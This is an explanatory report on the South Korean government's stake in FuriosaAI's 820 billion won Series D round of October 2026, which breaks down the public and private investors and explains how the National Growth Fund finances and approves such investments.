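# South Korean government investment in FuriosaAI's October 2026 Series D round

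## What is FuriosaAI, and what happened in its October 2026 funding round?

FuriosaAI is a South Korean company that designs chips for running artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centres. On October 29, 2026, it announced that it had raised 820 billion won (about $620 million) in a deal that valued the company at about 3.8 trillion won. The South Korean state was the largest investor. The National Growth Fund, a public and private financing programme for industries the government regards as strategic, invested 370 billion won, or 45% of the total. Two state-owned banks, the Korea Development Bank (KDB) and the Export-Import Bank of Korea, also invested.

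The government wants a domestic rival to Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate AI data centres. FuriosaAI is a candidate, though a small one. Before this round it had raised about 340 billion won in total, according to *정부 'AI 국가대표' 키운다...국민성장펀드, 퓨리오사AI에 8000억 베팅* (최, 2026), a report in the Korean daily Financial News. Its main chip had been in volume production for nine months at that point.

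### What the company makes

FuriosaAI designs neural processing units (NPUs), which are chips designed from the start for AI arithmetic. An AI model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights. To answer a question, a chatbot's computer turns the words into numbers and combines them with the weights through many billions of multiplications and additions. Most of this work is matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers, A and B, into a third. To get the entry in row i and column j of the result, the computer multiplies each number in row i of A by the corresponding number in column j of B and adds the products. No entry depends on another, so a chip that computes thousands of them at once finishes long before an ordinary processor, which handles a few at a time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), Nvidia's main product, also suit this work, although engineers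 first developed them to draw images.

FuriosaAI designs chips for inference, which is the use of a finished AI model. In training, developers run examples through a model and adjust its weights slightly after each batch, which can keep thousands of chips busy for weeks. During inference, the weights stay fixed and the chip only computes answers. A developer pays for a training run once, but every user request adds to the cost of inference, so the electricity used per answer matters a lot when choosing a chip. Tae Yoon-seon, an analyst at the brokerage KB Securities whom 최 quoted, argued that the AI infrastructure market is shifting from training towards inference and that demand for power-efficient NPUs is growing with it. Investors elsewhere have also backed inference chips. Groq (2025), an American inference chip company, announced $750 million in new funding in September 2025, at a valuation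 of $6.9 billion.

The company's current chip is RNGD (pronounced "renegade"). Peddie (2026) explained in *FuriosaAI raises $620 million for RNGD* that GPUs cut a model's calculations into two-dimensional matrix multiplications of a fixed size. RNGD uses a more general operation, tensor contraction. A tensor is a table with any number of dimensions, and a contraction multiplies two tensors along the dimensions they share and adds up the products. Matrix multiplication is the simplest case. A compiler (software that translates a model into instructions for the chip) fixes the order of the operations in advance, and the hardware follows that order. FuriosaAI argues that this design saves energy because fewer intermediate results have to travel between memory and processor. However, the chip depends heavily on the compiler, and part of it sits idle if the compiler schedules a model badly.

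FuriosaAI is "fabless", meaning it designs chips and pays another company to manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (TSMC) makes its RNGD chip, using what KoreaTechDesk identified as TSMC's 5-nanometre process, a generation of manufacturing technology. Fabless companies avoid the enormous cost of building a chip plant, but they must pay for manufacturing long before customers pay them, and they depend on the manufacturer having spare capacity. Some of the new money FuriosaAI spends on production also goes to Taiwan, which matters to anyone who sees the company as a national project.

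### From the first chip to Meta's offer

June Paik (Baek Joon-ho in Korean reports), who had worked at Samsung Electronics and the American chip company Advanced Micro Devices, started FuriosaAI in 2017 and still runs it. Its first chip, Warboy, came out in 2021. 최 described it as the first South Korean NPU for servers. According to a company statement that TechPowerUp reposted, Warboy targeted computer vision (the analysis of images and video), a narrower purpose than RNGD's.

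RNGD followed in 2024, when FuriosaAI sent the first samples to selected customers, but volume production began only in January 2026. That gap of about a year and a half is long in a market where Nvidia keeps releasing new products, and the company had little money to shorten it. By March 2025 it had raised roughly $115 million over four rounds, according to Data Center Dynamics.

That month, FuriosaAI reportedly rejected a takeover offer. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, had been in talks to acquire the company since the start of the year and offered $800 million, according to the one unnamed source in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Startup FuriosaAI Rejects Meta's $800 Million Offer* (2025). Both companies declined to comment. The Korea Times' *FuriosaAI rejects Meta's $800 mil. takeover offer* (2025), citing industry sources, added that Paik had told his staff and Meta of the decision.

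FuriosaAI seems to have rejected the offer for reasons other than price. TechRadar's *South Korea's hottest AI hardware startup reportedly said no to $800m acquisition*, citing the Korean newspaper Maeil Business, put the offer at about 1.2 trillion won, some 400 billion more than the company's estimated market value. Verdict, citing Bloomberg's source, attributed the refusal to disagreement over business direction and organisational structure. All of this comes from anonymous sources, but the accounts agree on the amount and the outcome, and nothing the company has done since contradicts them.

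So FuriosaAI stayed independent and needed money from elsewhere. Startups raise money in rounds, selling new shares each time at a price negotiated with the buyers. Early "seed" money comes first, then Series A, Series B and so on. A bridge round is a smaller sale between two lettered ones. In July 2025 FuriosaAI closed a $125 million Series C bridge round and gave its value as $735 million. The investors included KDB and the Industrial Bank of Korea, both state-owned banks. The state's involvement therefore predates the National Growth Fund, which the government launched in December 2025.

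A figure like $735 million can be a pre-money valuation, which is what investors and the company agree the business is worth before the new cash arrives, or a post-money valuation, which includes that cash. If a company is worth $80 million before a round and investors put in $20 million, it is worth $100 million afterwards and the new investors own a fifth of it. Companies usually quote the post-money figure. If FuriosaAI did so in 2025, the investors in the bridge round valued the existing business at about $610 million. That was well under what Meta had reportedly offered four months earlier, so refusing the offer appeared at that point to have cost shareholders money.

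### The Series D round

By January 2026, FuriosaAI had hired the American bank Morgan Stanley and the Korean brokerage Mirae Asset Securities to advise on its next round and hoped to raise between $300 million and $500 million, according to people cited in a Bloomberg report that BusinessWorld (2026) carried. They also said the company was considering a stock market listing as early as 2027. Later in the year, KoreaTechDesk reported a fundraising target of up to 700 billion won.

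The final amount was higher still, at $620 million, or 820 billion won, with a post-money valuation of approximately $2.9 billion, according to the company's press release, which the trade site Design & Reuse published as *FuriosaAI Secures $620 Million Series D*. 전 (2026), in *퓨리오사AI, 8200억 시리즈D 투자유치…기업가치 3.8조*, a report for ZDNet Korea, gave the valuation as about 3.8 trillion won and noted that the company had far exceeded its original target. The National Growth Fund's 370 billion won accounts for the excess. The other investors contributed 450 billion won, about $340 million, which is near the bottom of the range that FuriosaAI set out to raise in January. The totals don't show whether they would have invested as much without the state's participation.

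Dividing 820 billion won by $620 million gives an exchange rate of about 1,323 won to the dollar. The fund's contribution, 370 billion won or $280 million, gives almost the same rate, so it is safe to use for the rest of the round. It is less safe for older figures, since Meta's offer of $800 million, or 1.2 trillion won, implies 1,500 won to the dollar. Some of that difference is rounding, but the won was also weaker in early 2025, so growth looks somewhat better in dollars than in won.

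| Investors | Million dollars | Billion won |
|---|---|---|
| National Growth Fund | 280 | 370 |
| Existing shareholders, including KDB | 125 | about 170 |
| Foreign investors | 110 | about 145 |
| United Asset Management Company (UAMCO) | 30 | about 40 |
| Export-Import Bank of Korea, Hanwha Asset Management and others | about 75 | about 95 |
| Total | 620 | 820 |

Peddie calculated that the three largest groups invested $515 million and noted that FuriosaAI had not attributed the other $105 million to named investors. That remainder is the last line before the total. UAMCO, a Korean asset manager, supplied $30 million of it. FuriosaAI called UAMCO the largest new domestic investor after the National Growth Fund, so the Export-Import Bank and Hanwha can each have invested at most $30 million. At least $15 million or so therefore came from investors outside these lists.

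Most press coverage, including Dina's *FuriosaAI Series D* (2026), led with the fourfold rise in valuation from $735 million. That is correct, but the new figure includes the $620 million in cash that investors had just put in. Without it, the business was worth about $2.3 billion, roughly three times the 2025 figure. That is also nearly three times Meta's offer in dollars, and about two and a half times in won, so the shareholders who held out in 2025 have done well on paper.

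FuriosaAI's valuation of 3.8 trillion won applies the price of the new shares, which make up a little over a fifth of the company, to all its shares. The largest buyer, a fund with a policy purpose, approved its investment at the end of May. By June, according to 최, KB Securities put the pre-money valuation at about 3 trillion won and expected 3.8 trillion after the round, almost exactly the October figures. The private investors that FuriosaAI announced in October thus seem to have accepted a valuation that had already been proposed when the state committed itself, though they were free to refuse it. This makes the 3.8 trillion won weaker evidence of the company's market value than if a private investor had set the price, especially since its revenue was still very small.

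The foreign investors are the best check on that price because they have no reason to support South Korean industrial policy. Together they invested $110 million, 18% of the round. The largest was Infinitum, an American investment firm that specialises in AI chips. Infinitum knows the field and has also backed Groq. 전 credited it with leading a large investment in that company, but for the September 2025 round, at least, Groq named Disruptive as the leader and listed Infinitum among several existing backers that invested again. FuriosaAI's other foreign investors were Cisco Investments, the investment arm of the American network equipment company, the American firms Jericho Capital and Worldline Capital, NeoFort Holding of Abu Dhabi, and QUDA Capital Partners of Singapore. QUDA's founder, Charlie Foo, is a former Nvidia executive, which lends its investment some weight, but he is hardly an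 outsider because he is also FuriosaAI's principal adviser.

Existing shareholders put in slightly more, $125 million. All three original seed investors returned: the internet company Naver, the venture capital firm DSC Investment, which has joined every round since 2017, and KDB Capital. Kakao Investment and Nextrans, which first invested in the bridge round, increased their stakes. Their absence would have been a bad sign, but the return of existing investors is weaker evidence in the company's favor than a new investor's arrival, because they already own shares whose value depends on the company getting funded. The $125 million includes KDB's contribution, so not all of it is private money.

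FuriosaAI's release named three uses for the money but gave no amount for any of them. One is to make more RNGD chips, with 20,000 planned for 2026 and more than 40,000 for 2027. Dina reported that the company says it has secured the factory capacity and memory for these, although memory chips are scarce. Another use is software, which matters because the chips depend on their compiler. Customers who have built their systems around Nvidia's GPUs will not switch if their models run badly or need rewriting, so FuriosaAI has to keep its tools compatible with those developers already use, such as PyTorch, a programming framework for AI models.

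The remaining use of the money is a third-generation chip, which FuriosaAI is developing with the American chip company Broadcom for the very large data centres that cloud companies run. 최 reported that the chip would use a 2-nanometre manufacturing process and an upcoming generation of high-bandwidth memory (memory chips stacked close to the processor for faster data access). 최 also reported that the two companies were discussing a production deal worth more than 200 billion won. A deal of that size would take about a quarter of the round.

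## Which state bodies invested, and how much did each put in?

Three state bodies bought shares in the Series D round for a combined 420 billion won, just over half of the total. Most of it came from the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund, the public part of the National Growth Fund. KDB also invested some of its own money, and the Export-Import Bank of Korea (KEXIM) made a smaller purchase.

| State body | Billion won | Million dollars | Share of the round |
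|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Strategic Industry Fund | 370 | 280 | 45.1% |
| KDB, with its own money | 30 | 22 | 3.7% |
| KEXIM | 20 | about 15 | 2.4% |
| Total | 420 | about 317 | 51.2% |

Digital Today reported the first two amounts in May 2026, when the government approved the investment. FuriosaAI's own release, on Design & Reuse, gives matching figures in dollars. KDB's $22 million converts to 29 billion won at the round's exchange rate, and rounding could explain the difference from 30 billion. KEXIM announced its 20 billion won in June. FuriosaAI later confirmed that the bank had invested but gave no amount, so the table lists the promised amount on the assumption that KEXIM paid it.

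The dollar value of KEXIM's 20 billion won investment depends on the date of the exchange rate used. TXF's *Kexim invests KRW20bn in FuriosaAI* (2026), a trade report from June, put it at $12.88 million, which implies about 1,553 won to the dollar. At the rate implied by FuriosaAI's October figures, it is $15 million.

The three state bodies provided a narrow majority of the round, 10 billion won more than the 410 billion that made up half. Without KEXIM, the state's share would have been 49%. This majority is only of the new money, which bought little more than a fifth of the company.

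### Why many reports say 800 billion won

Some reports give the National Growth Fund's investment as more than twice the actual amount. After the fund's investment review committee approved the deal on May 28, Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund to Directly Invest 800 Billion Won in FuriosaAI* quoted an official of the Financial Services Commission (FSC), the regulator that oversees the fund, describing "a direct investment of approximately 800 billion won". That amount would have been 98% of the round.

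The whole round was planned at 800 billion won. Digital Today also called that sum a direct investment, but reported that the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund and KDB would supply only 400 billion won of it. Their share was policy finance, meaning money that state institutions lend or invest to serve government aims. FuriosaAI was raising the other 400 billion won from private investors. Digital Today listed Naver, Korea Investment Partners, KDB Capital, Woori Financial Group, Hanwha Asset Management and unnamed overseas investors among them.

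The official's wording probably caused much of the confusion. The committee had approved support for an 800 billion won plan, and the National Growth Fund combines public and private money, so an official could loosely describe the whole sum as the fund's investment. Asia Business Daily mentioned the 370 billion won, but as part of an 800 billion won contribution by the fund, so a reader would naturally assume that the fund was also paying the other 430 billion.

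Financial News (2026) likewise opened a June report by attributing an 800 billion won investment to the fund. It then gave the right components, but in a confusing sentence that seems to add 400 billion won of policy finance to the fund's 370 billion. With another 400 billion from private investors, the total would be 1.17 trillion won. The components add up to 800 billion only if the policy finance includes the fund's 370 billion.

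The round that closed in October stayed close to the May plan. The three state bodies invested 420 billion of the 820 billion won, leaving 400 billion, the amount the plan expected from private investors. KEXIM's 20 billion won, which Digital Today's breakdown did not include, equals the difference between the planned and final totals. The round far exceeded FuriosaAI's original target, as 전 noted, but the government was already working with a figure of 800 billion won by the end of May. The final total is therefore little evidence of a late surge in private demand.

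### How KEXIM came to buy shares in a startup

KEXIM mainly lends to Korean exporters and guarantees their borrowing. Until June 2026, it could buy shares only in companies that already had a loan or guarantee from it, according to *수은, 퓨리오사AI에 200억 직접투자...첫 벤처기업 지분투자* (문, 2026). That condition was hard for startups to meet because young companies with little revenue can rarely carry large loans.

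An amendment to the Export-Import Bank of Korea Act removed the condition. The amended law and its enforcement decree came fully into force on June 24, 2026. TXF gives the date as November 24, but this is probably an error, because its report was published on June 30 and treated the law as already in force.

KEXIM announced the FuriosaAI purchase on June 30, six days after the change. The bank had probably prepared the investment while the old rule still applied, because six days is very little time to examine a chip company and agree on terms. The purchase was KEXIM's first direct investment in a startup. The bank agreed to buy redeemable convertible preferred shares, which it can convert into ordinary shares or, under set conditions, return for repayment.

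The old rule had an advantage, because a bank that has lent to a company has already studied its accounts and can see whether it pays on time. KEXIM did not need that history to buy shares in FuriosaAI, which had only just begun volume production. The sum is small, but the legal change also lets KEXIM make similar investments in other startups.

### Do KDB Capital and UAMCO count as public?

The 51% leaves out two investors with ties to state-owned or commercial banks. One is KDB Capital, a finance company owned by KDB. Digital Today listed it among the private investors in the May plan, and there is some reason to treat it that way. KDB Capital was one of FuriosaAI's original seed investors, long before the National Growth Fund existed, so its decision to invest again may have had little to do with the government's programme. But if FuriosaAI fails, KDB Capital's loss is also a loss for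 KDB and therefore for the state, so its investment should be included in any count of the public money at risk.

FuriosaAI has not said how much KDB Capital invested. Existing shareholders put in $125 million, including $22 million from KDB. The other $103 million came from KDB Capital and at least four other investors, so KDB Capital put in less than that, possibly much less. Every 10 billion won from KDB Capital would add 1.2 percentage points to the public share. If it matched the 30 billion won from KDB, its parent, the public share would rise from 51% to 55%.

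UAMCO invested $30 million, or about 40 billion won, but whether it counts as a state body is harder to settle. It mainly buys bad loans (loans that borrowers have stopped repaying properly). Samil PwC's *부실채권(NPL) 시장동향* (2026), an accounting firm's review of that market, found that UAMCO bought 43.9% of the bad loans that Korean banks sold between 2021 and 2025. A fast-growing chip designer is an unusual investment for a bad-loan buyer, but the FuriosaAI shares equal only about half a percent of UAMCO's total assets, which were about 8.1 trillion won in September 2025.

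Major Korean commercial banks established UAMCO as a joint venture in 2009, according to Altss' investor directory entry *UAMCO*. That makes it more private than KDB Capital, but the government has used it for public purposes. In *UAMCO To Expand Its Role Into Corporate Restructuring* (2015), the Financial Services Commission (FSC) announced that UAMCO would provide 3.25 trillion won to restructure financially troubled companies by buying their debts and shares through private equity funds. The FSC hoped this would shift the initiative from creditor banks to "market forces", so it evidently saw UAMCO as part of the market even while announcing a policy task for it.

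State-owned banks may hold part of UAMCO, which would make part of its $30 million indirectly public. Without a breakdown of UAMCO's shareholders, the exact public share of the round is uncertain. It is 51% if state banks own none of UAMCO and 56% if all of UAMCO's money counts as public. A one-third holding would add about 1.6 percentage points to the lower figure.

| Investors counted as public | Billion won | Share of the round |
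|---|---|---|
| Advanced Strategic Industry Fund only | 370 | 45% |
| The fund, KDB and KEXIM | 420 | 51% |
| The fund, KDB, KEXIM and all of UAMCO | about 460 | 56% |
| The same four and KDB Capital, if it paid 30 billion won | about 490 | 60% |

The 51% figure is the most useful of these because it covers only institutions that clearly belong to the state and whose contributions are known. The 60% figure relies on a guess about KDB Capital and treats UAMCO as wholly public, which is doubtful because commercial banks set it up as a joint venture.

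### What remains unattributed

Investors and FuriosaAI have disclosed $560 million of the $620 million round. FuriosaAI's published figures add up to $545 million, which includes KDB's investment under existing shareholders, and KEXIM invested another $15 million. About $60 million (75 to 80 billion won, depending on rounding), or roughly a tenth of the round, remains unaccounted for.

Some of that came from Hanwha Asset Management, which invested an undisclosed amount of at most $30 million. At least about $30 million must therefore have come from investors that FuriosaAI did not name. These may include Korea Investment Partners and Woori Financial Group, which were both on the list in May but do not appear in FuriosaAI's release. They may equally have dropped out and been replaced.

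Any state money in this remainder would raise the public share by at most 10 percentage points, but a large undisclosed state investor seems unlikely. FuriosaAI named KEXIM, which invested only about $15 million, and emphasized that this was the bank's first startup investment. It would have had little reason to leave out a bigger public backer.

### State money from earlier rounds

KDB was already an investor in FuriosaAI when it took part in the company's 80 billion won Series B round in 2021, according to Buaeri in *Naver Makes Follow-up Investment in AI Semiconductor Startup 'PuriOsaAI'*.

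State banks invested more heavily in the bridge round of July 2025. Asia Business Daily's *FuriosaAI Raises 170 Billion Won in Series C Bridge* reported that KDB invested 30 billion won and the Industrial Bank of Korea (IBK) 10 billion. Two IBK affiliates, IBK Securities and IBK Venture Investment, added 6 billion and 5 billion. Together they invested 51 billion won, or 30% of the round. About 40 institutions took part, and KDB's contribution was the largest that Asia Business Daily listed. IBK and its affiliates were second with a combined 21 billion won, just ahead of the private equity firm Keystone Partners with 20 billion. The 51 billion excludes 11.6 billion won from the Eugene-Growth Finance Fund, which may have had public backers.

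Investors in that round valued FuriosaAI at 830 billion won before the new money and 1 trillion won after it. The $735 million valuation that the company announced in 2025 was therefore a post-money figure. The state banks' 51 billion won bought about 5% of the company at the time.

Seo (2025), in *IBK, Invests 10 Billion Won in AI Semiconductor Company 'FuriosaAI'*, reported that IBK had also provided startup loans, venture capital and technology financing since FuriosaAI's early days. The bank used IBK Venture Loan, which combines lending with investment, to cover the company's cash shortage before it had contracts for mass production. IBK presented its 2025 share purchase as part of the government's strategy for national technologies, so the policy motive also predates the National Growth Fund.

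After the bridge round, FuriosaAI put its total funding to date at $246 million, or about 340 billion won. The Series D round brings that to about 1.16 trillion won. Of this total, 471 billion won, or at least 41%, can be traced to state bodies, which invested 51 billion in 2025 and 420 billion in 2026. The state's true share is higher, because the 471 billion excludes what KDB invested before 2025 and everything from KDB Capital.

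The state-owned banks and their affiliates invested 51 billion won in 2025, and KDB and KEXIM invested a similar amount, 50 billion won, in 2026. Almost all of the increase in identified state money between the two rounds came from the National Growth Fund.

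## What is the National Growth Fund, and how did its money reach FuriosaAI?

The National Growth Fund is a five-year financing programme that the government launched in December 2025. Its target is 150 trillion won, half from state-guaranteed bonds and half from private investors. FuriosaAI's 370 billion won came from the public half, the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund, which KDB runs and finances by issuing the bonds. Because of the state guarantee, bondholders are repaid even if FuriosaAI fails, and the public bears the fund's loss.

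### From chip loans to buying shares

The programme grew out of a scheme, begun in 2024, to offer semiconductor companies 17 trillion won in low-interest loans through KDB over three years. Kim Ki-tae, the FSC official who designed the scheme, recalled in The Asia Business Daily's *From Low-Interest Semiconductor Loans to a 150 Trillion Won Fund* that some had wanted direct subsidies, but the government could not afford large ones. Loans cost the state less because the borrower repays the principal and the state pays only for the discount on the interest.

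In March 2025 the government proposed a fund of up to 50 trillion won that could also take stakes in companies. According to the law firm BKL's summary of the proposal, *SOUTH KOREAN GOVERNMENT ANNOUNCES 「PLAN TO ESTABLISH HIGH-TECH STRATEGIC INDUSTRY FUND」* (2025), the loan scheme had been too small and had been limited by regulation and its reliance on loans. The National Assembly authorised the new fund on August 27, 2025, by amending the Korea Development Bank Act. The amendment also raised the bank's capital ceiling by 50%, according to MLex's *South Korea approves plan to sharply raise financial support for AI sector* (2025). Two weeks later the government presented a plan three times the size of the March proposal, with 75 trillion won in the public part.

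Kim wanted to avoid what he saw as the faults of earlier policy funds. The government and KDB supplied the first money for those funds, and private managers raised the rest and chose the companies. The managers put returns first, and their average investment was only 5 to 6 billion won. The National Growth Fund's purchase of FuriosaAI shares was more than sixty times that size. But buying shares directly removes a check on the government's enthusiasm, because no private manager has to answer to other investors for the returns.

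### What the 150 trillion won includes

The Financial Services Commission's *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025) divided the fund's total among four channels, of which direct investment is the smallest.

| Channel | Trillion won over five years | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Direct investment | 15 | Buying shares in a named company or project |
| Indirect investment | 35 | Investing through private managers, who choose the companies |
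| Infrastructure investment | 50 | Financing data centres, industrial complexes and energy projects |
| Low-interest loans | 50 | Lending for factories and research, at about 2% interest |

In July 2026, seven months after the launch, the government decided to expand the programme to 200 trillion won. Annual support would rise from 30 to 40 trillion won and direct investment from 3 to 5 trillion, according to 박 and 김 (2026), in *국민성장펀드 50조 늘려 200조… 우주항공 등 미래전략산업도 지원*. The increases take effect in 2027, according to 류 (2026), in *국민성장펀드, 내년 13.5조 집행…첨단산업 투자 본궤도*. One year at 30 trillion and four at 40 trillion total 190 trillion, so the government must exceed its annual target in at least one year to reach 200 trillion. By early December, approvals for 2026 had passed 32 trillion won, already above that year's 30 trillion target, as 박 (2026) reported in *국민성장펀드에 7.2조원 뭉칫돈···첨단산업 모험자본 공급 본격화*.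 By then, the indirect channel had raised 7.18 trillion won in 17 funds, nearly twice its goal for the year.

These totals count private money as well as public. In November 2026, for example, the FSC announced a "direct investment" of 440.8 billion won in a Hyundai Motor Group company that will buy AI chips and lease them to the group's affiliates. Hyundai affiliates are paying 224.8 billion won of that, and the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund is paying the other 216 billion (도, 2026, *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인*). The FSC likewise called FuriosaAI's whole 800 billion won plan a direct investment. If the annual 3 trillion won for direct investment also includes private money, FuriosaAI's plan took up more than a quarter of it in the programme's first year. The fund's own share of the plan, 370 billion won, is only half a percent of the 75 trillion won in guaranteed bonds.

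### From bond buyers to FuriosaAI

The fund has to borrow before it can invest. KDB issues bonds for the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund, and investors buy them because the state has promised to pay if the fund cannot. The fund then uses the proceeds to lend to companies or, as with FuriosaAI, to buy their shares.

When the fund borrows to buy shares, it owes interest on its bonds from the start, but a young chip company may pay its shareholders nothing for years. At an interest rate of 3%, for example, 370 billion won of bonds would cost about 11 billion won a year. Under the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025), KDB is to contribute enough money to cover the interest. Repayment of the principal depends on what the investments eventually return.

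KDB expects to issue up to 18 trillion won of these bonds in 2027. 류 reported that 13.5 trillion would go to projects that the fund approves in 2026 and 2027, 2.8 trillion would replace older bonds, and 1.6 trillion would keep enough cash available. (These figures are rounded.) The bonds can run for up to 19 years, which suits slow investments, but some of the fund's borrowing falls due much sooner, as the 2.8 trillion for replacing older bonds shows. The fund cannot count on selling its FuriosaAI shares by a given date, so it may have to repay one set of bonds by issuing another, at whatever interest rate investors then demand.

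The guarantee covers principal and interest. On August 12, 2026, the FSC adopted an opinion on KDB's guarantee request for 2027. KDB then applies to the finance ministry, and the Cabinet and the National Assembly must both agree. The National Assembly therefore has a say in how much the fund may borrow with the state's backing, but the fund's committees choose the companies.

### Who bears the losses

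If FuriosaAI failed and its shares became worthless, the fund would lose 370 billion won and still owe its bondholders that amount. It could repay them from profits on other investments or by issuing new bonds. If it could do neither, the state would have to pay under the guarantee. One failure of this size would probably not require the state to pay, because the fund is so much larger. The guarantee matters most if many investments fail together, which is possible when a fund concentrates on a few industries. But the loss is public in either case, because the state gives up any profits from other companies that are used to cover it. KDB would bear the loss of its 30 billion won on its own accounts.

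The government's September 2025 plan included 1 trillion won from the 2026 budget that would take a "subordinated" position, meaning that it absorbs losses before other investors do. The government uses the same arrangement in a separate fund that it sells to ordinary savers, where the state's subordinated money makes up 20%. Some of the smaller funds inside that one had already lost money by September 2026, an FSC official told NewsTomato (*(단독)국민성장펀드 2차 앞두고…당국 "1차 손실방어 현황 필요하면 공개"*, 2026). FuriosaAI's financing appears to have no such protection. The only public sources that Digital Today listed in May were the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund and KDB, with no money from the budget.

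It is less clear whether the fund protects FuriosaAI's private investors from losses. In April 2026 the Financial Services Commission's *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years* (2026) announced that public money would take the subordinated position in high-risk projects and those needing long-term capital. FuriosaAI could fit either description. Digital Today reported that half of the support for a data centre project in the same package would be subordinated loans, but it did not report a similar term for the FuriosaAI shares. Without such a term, each investor in the round bears the loss on its own shares.

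In March 2026 the FSC gave private financial firms another kind of protection, exempting them from regulatory sanctions over losses on investments alongside the fund unless they act with intent or gross negligence. Financial News' *Liability Exemptions Granted to Financial Firms* (2026) gave the example of a bank or securities firm that buys new shares in a company together with the fund, as some Korean institutions did at FuriosaAI. The exemption does not reimburse losses, but it removes one reason for a bank employee to reject a risky deal. A Korean financial firm's decision to invest beside the state is therefore slightly weaker evidence about FuriosaAI than it otherwise would be.

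### Who decides

Ministers set the programme's general direction. A ministerial meeting under the deputy prime minister coordinates the ministries, and a strategy committee of public and private experts advises on which industries to support and how. Individual investments go through an investment deliberation committee and a fund management deliberation committee, and the strategy committee has no vote on them. A secretariat at KDB does the administrative and preparatory work. The FSC oversees the programme through its own team, which includes officials on loan from ten ministries.

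The March 2025 plan proposed a seven-member council to decide on individual investments and loans. A National Assembly committee would recommend two members. The finance minister, the industry minister, the FSC chairman and the head of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry would recommend one each, and KDB's chairman would nominate one of the bank's employees. The executive branch and state-owned KDB would therefore choose four of the seven members, enough to approve an investment by simple majority without the votes of those recommended by parliament or business. The government may have changed the membership before the launch.

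Press reports differ on which body gave final approval. Digital Today attributed FuriosaAI's approval to the investment review committee, whereas another report attributed the November decisions to the fund management deliberation committee. The FSC announced both sets of decisions as approvals, so the difference may come from translation.

### From the minister's visit to the closing

On February 11, 2026, months before the fund approved the investment, industry minister Kim Jung-kwan visited FuriosaAI's Seoul offices for a meeting on how to help leading AI chip companies grow. The company had begun volume production only weeks earlier. A photograph in Financial News' *Government to Foster 'National AI Champions'* (2026) shows Kim looking into a server room as chief executive June Paik explains the equipment.

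Lee Eog-weon, chairman of the Financial Services Commission (FSC), toured FuriosaAI's headquarters on May 12 and met other Korean AI firms there, according to the FSC's *FSC Chairman visits Furiosa AI headquarters* (2026). He said the National Growth Fund had approved 2 trillion won for AI between January and April, and that the government would align financial policy more closely with industrial policy so that technologically promising companies could get funding.

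Approval followed sixteen days later, on May 28. Reviews of investments this large normally take longer, so the secretariat was probably well into its work when Lee visited. The visit is therefore weak evidence that he influenced the result. Still, a committee member who wanted to reject FuriosaAI would have had to do so soon after the head of the overseeing agency had publicly visited the company.

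The committee approved five projects that day, worth 4.14 trillion won in total. This brought the programme's total to 12.5 trillion won across 16 projects. Besides FuriosaAI, the committee approved funding for two Smilegate group data centres (counted as one project), a vaccine, a battery materials plant and a maker of electrical equipment for data centres. Asia Business Daily reported amounts for the five projects that add up to only 1.84 trillion won, and did not explain the other 2.3 trillion.

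FuriosaAI had started volume production but did not yet have large sales, and the committee wanted to keep it from running short of money in the meantime, according to Digital Today. An FSC official told Asia Business Daily that FuriosaAI had "independent competitiveness in the field of design" and that the investment should help it become a global company "without any capital gaps". The FSC also wanted to support FuriosaAI's next chip and the wider Korean AI chip industry.

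The funding gap is a problem for a fast-growing chip company even if its product is profitable. FuriosaAI plans to make 20,000 chips in 2026 and at least 40,000 in 2027. To pay for the 2027 chips with 2026 revenue, it would have to sell each chip for at least twice what it cost to make, and for more than that to cover salaries and the development of its next product. The faster production grows, the higher the price has to be relative to the cost.

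A loan would suit this need poorly. Banks prefer borrowers with collateral, as Kim noted, and a company without a factory has little to offer. If BKL's summary is right, the March 2025 plan also excluded ordinary working capital (money for day-to-day operations) from the fund's low-interest loans. Buying shares avoids both obstacles, and FuriosaAI owes no monthly interest on the money.

The purchase did stretch the programme's original purpose. In September 2025 the FSC described direct investment as a way to set up new companies or production facilities and to help technology companies with mergers and acquisitions. In April 2026 it still spoke of companies that needed large, long-term investments in facilities or production lines. FuriosaAI will spend its money on design, software and chips made in another company's factory. The government could reasonably argue that a chip designer's value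 lies in its designs. But an unfinished chip design may have almost no resale value if the company fails, while a factory keeps some.

The round took another five months to close. KEXIM announced its smaller investment on June 30, as 문 reported, and FuriosaAI announced on October 29 that the round was complete. 전 described the National Growth Fund as the round's lead investor. The committee's decision in May authorized the investment, but the fund may not have paid until much later. The programme's totals likewise measure approvals, and companies receive the money only as their projects go ahead.

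### KDB's several roles

KDB is involved in almost every stage of this investment. It issues the bonds for the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund, contributes the money to pay the interest on them, and houses the secretariat. It also invested 30 billion won of its own in the Series D round, had been a FuriosaAI shareholder since at least 2021, and owns KDB Capital, one of the company's first investors.

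This arrangement has some advantages, because a bank that has owned shares in a company for five years has seen its accounts and knows whether its managers keep their promises. A new public fund would take months to learn this. KDB also has a formal reason to invest alongside the fund, because it has set aside 25 trillion won of its own 250 trillion won support programme for loans and investments linked to the National Growth Fund, according to The Asia Business Daily.

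But KDB, which hosts the fund's secretariat, also stood to gain from the fund's decision, because a higher price for the fund's shares would raise the value of KDB's own stake. KDB invested 30 billion won in the July 2025 bridge round for about 3% of the company, and at the Series D price that stake is worth about 90 billion won on paper.

KDB's earlier investments in FuriosaAI probably had little effect on the price the fund paid. If the fund overpaid, most of the benefit went to shareholders other than KDB, and KDB itself bought new shares at the same price. A more serious concern is whether KDB could have recommended a refusal. Without new money, FuriosaAI might have had to cut its production plans or sell shares at a low price, and KDB's earlier investments would have lost value. KDB therefore had a reason to want the deal approved at almost any reasonable price.

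The bank is also under pressure to approve deals quickly. Its chairman, Park Sang-jin, has said he wants to reach the programme's 30 trillion won target for 2026 ahead of schedule. A volume target gives the bank a reason to approve deals, while the results of a bad investment may not appear for years.

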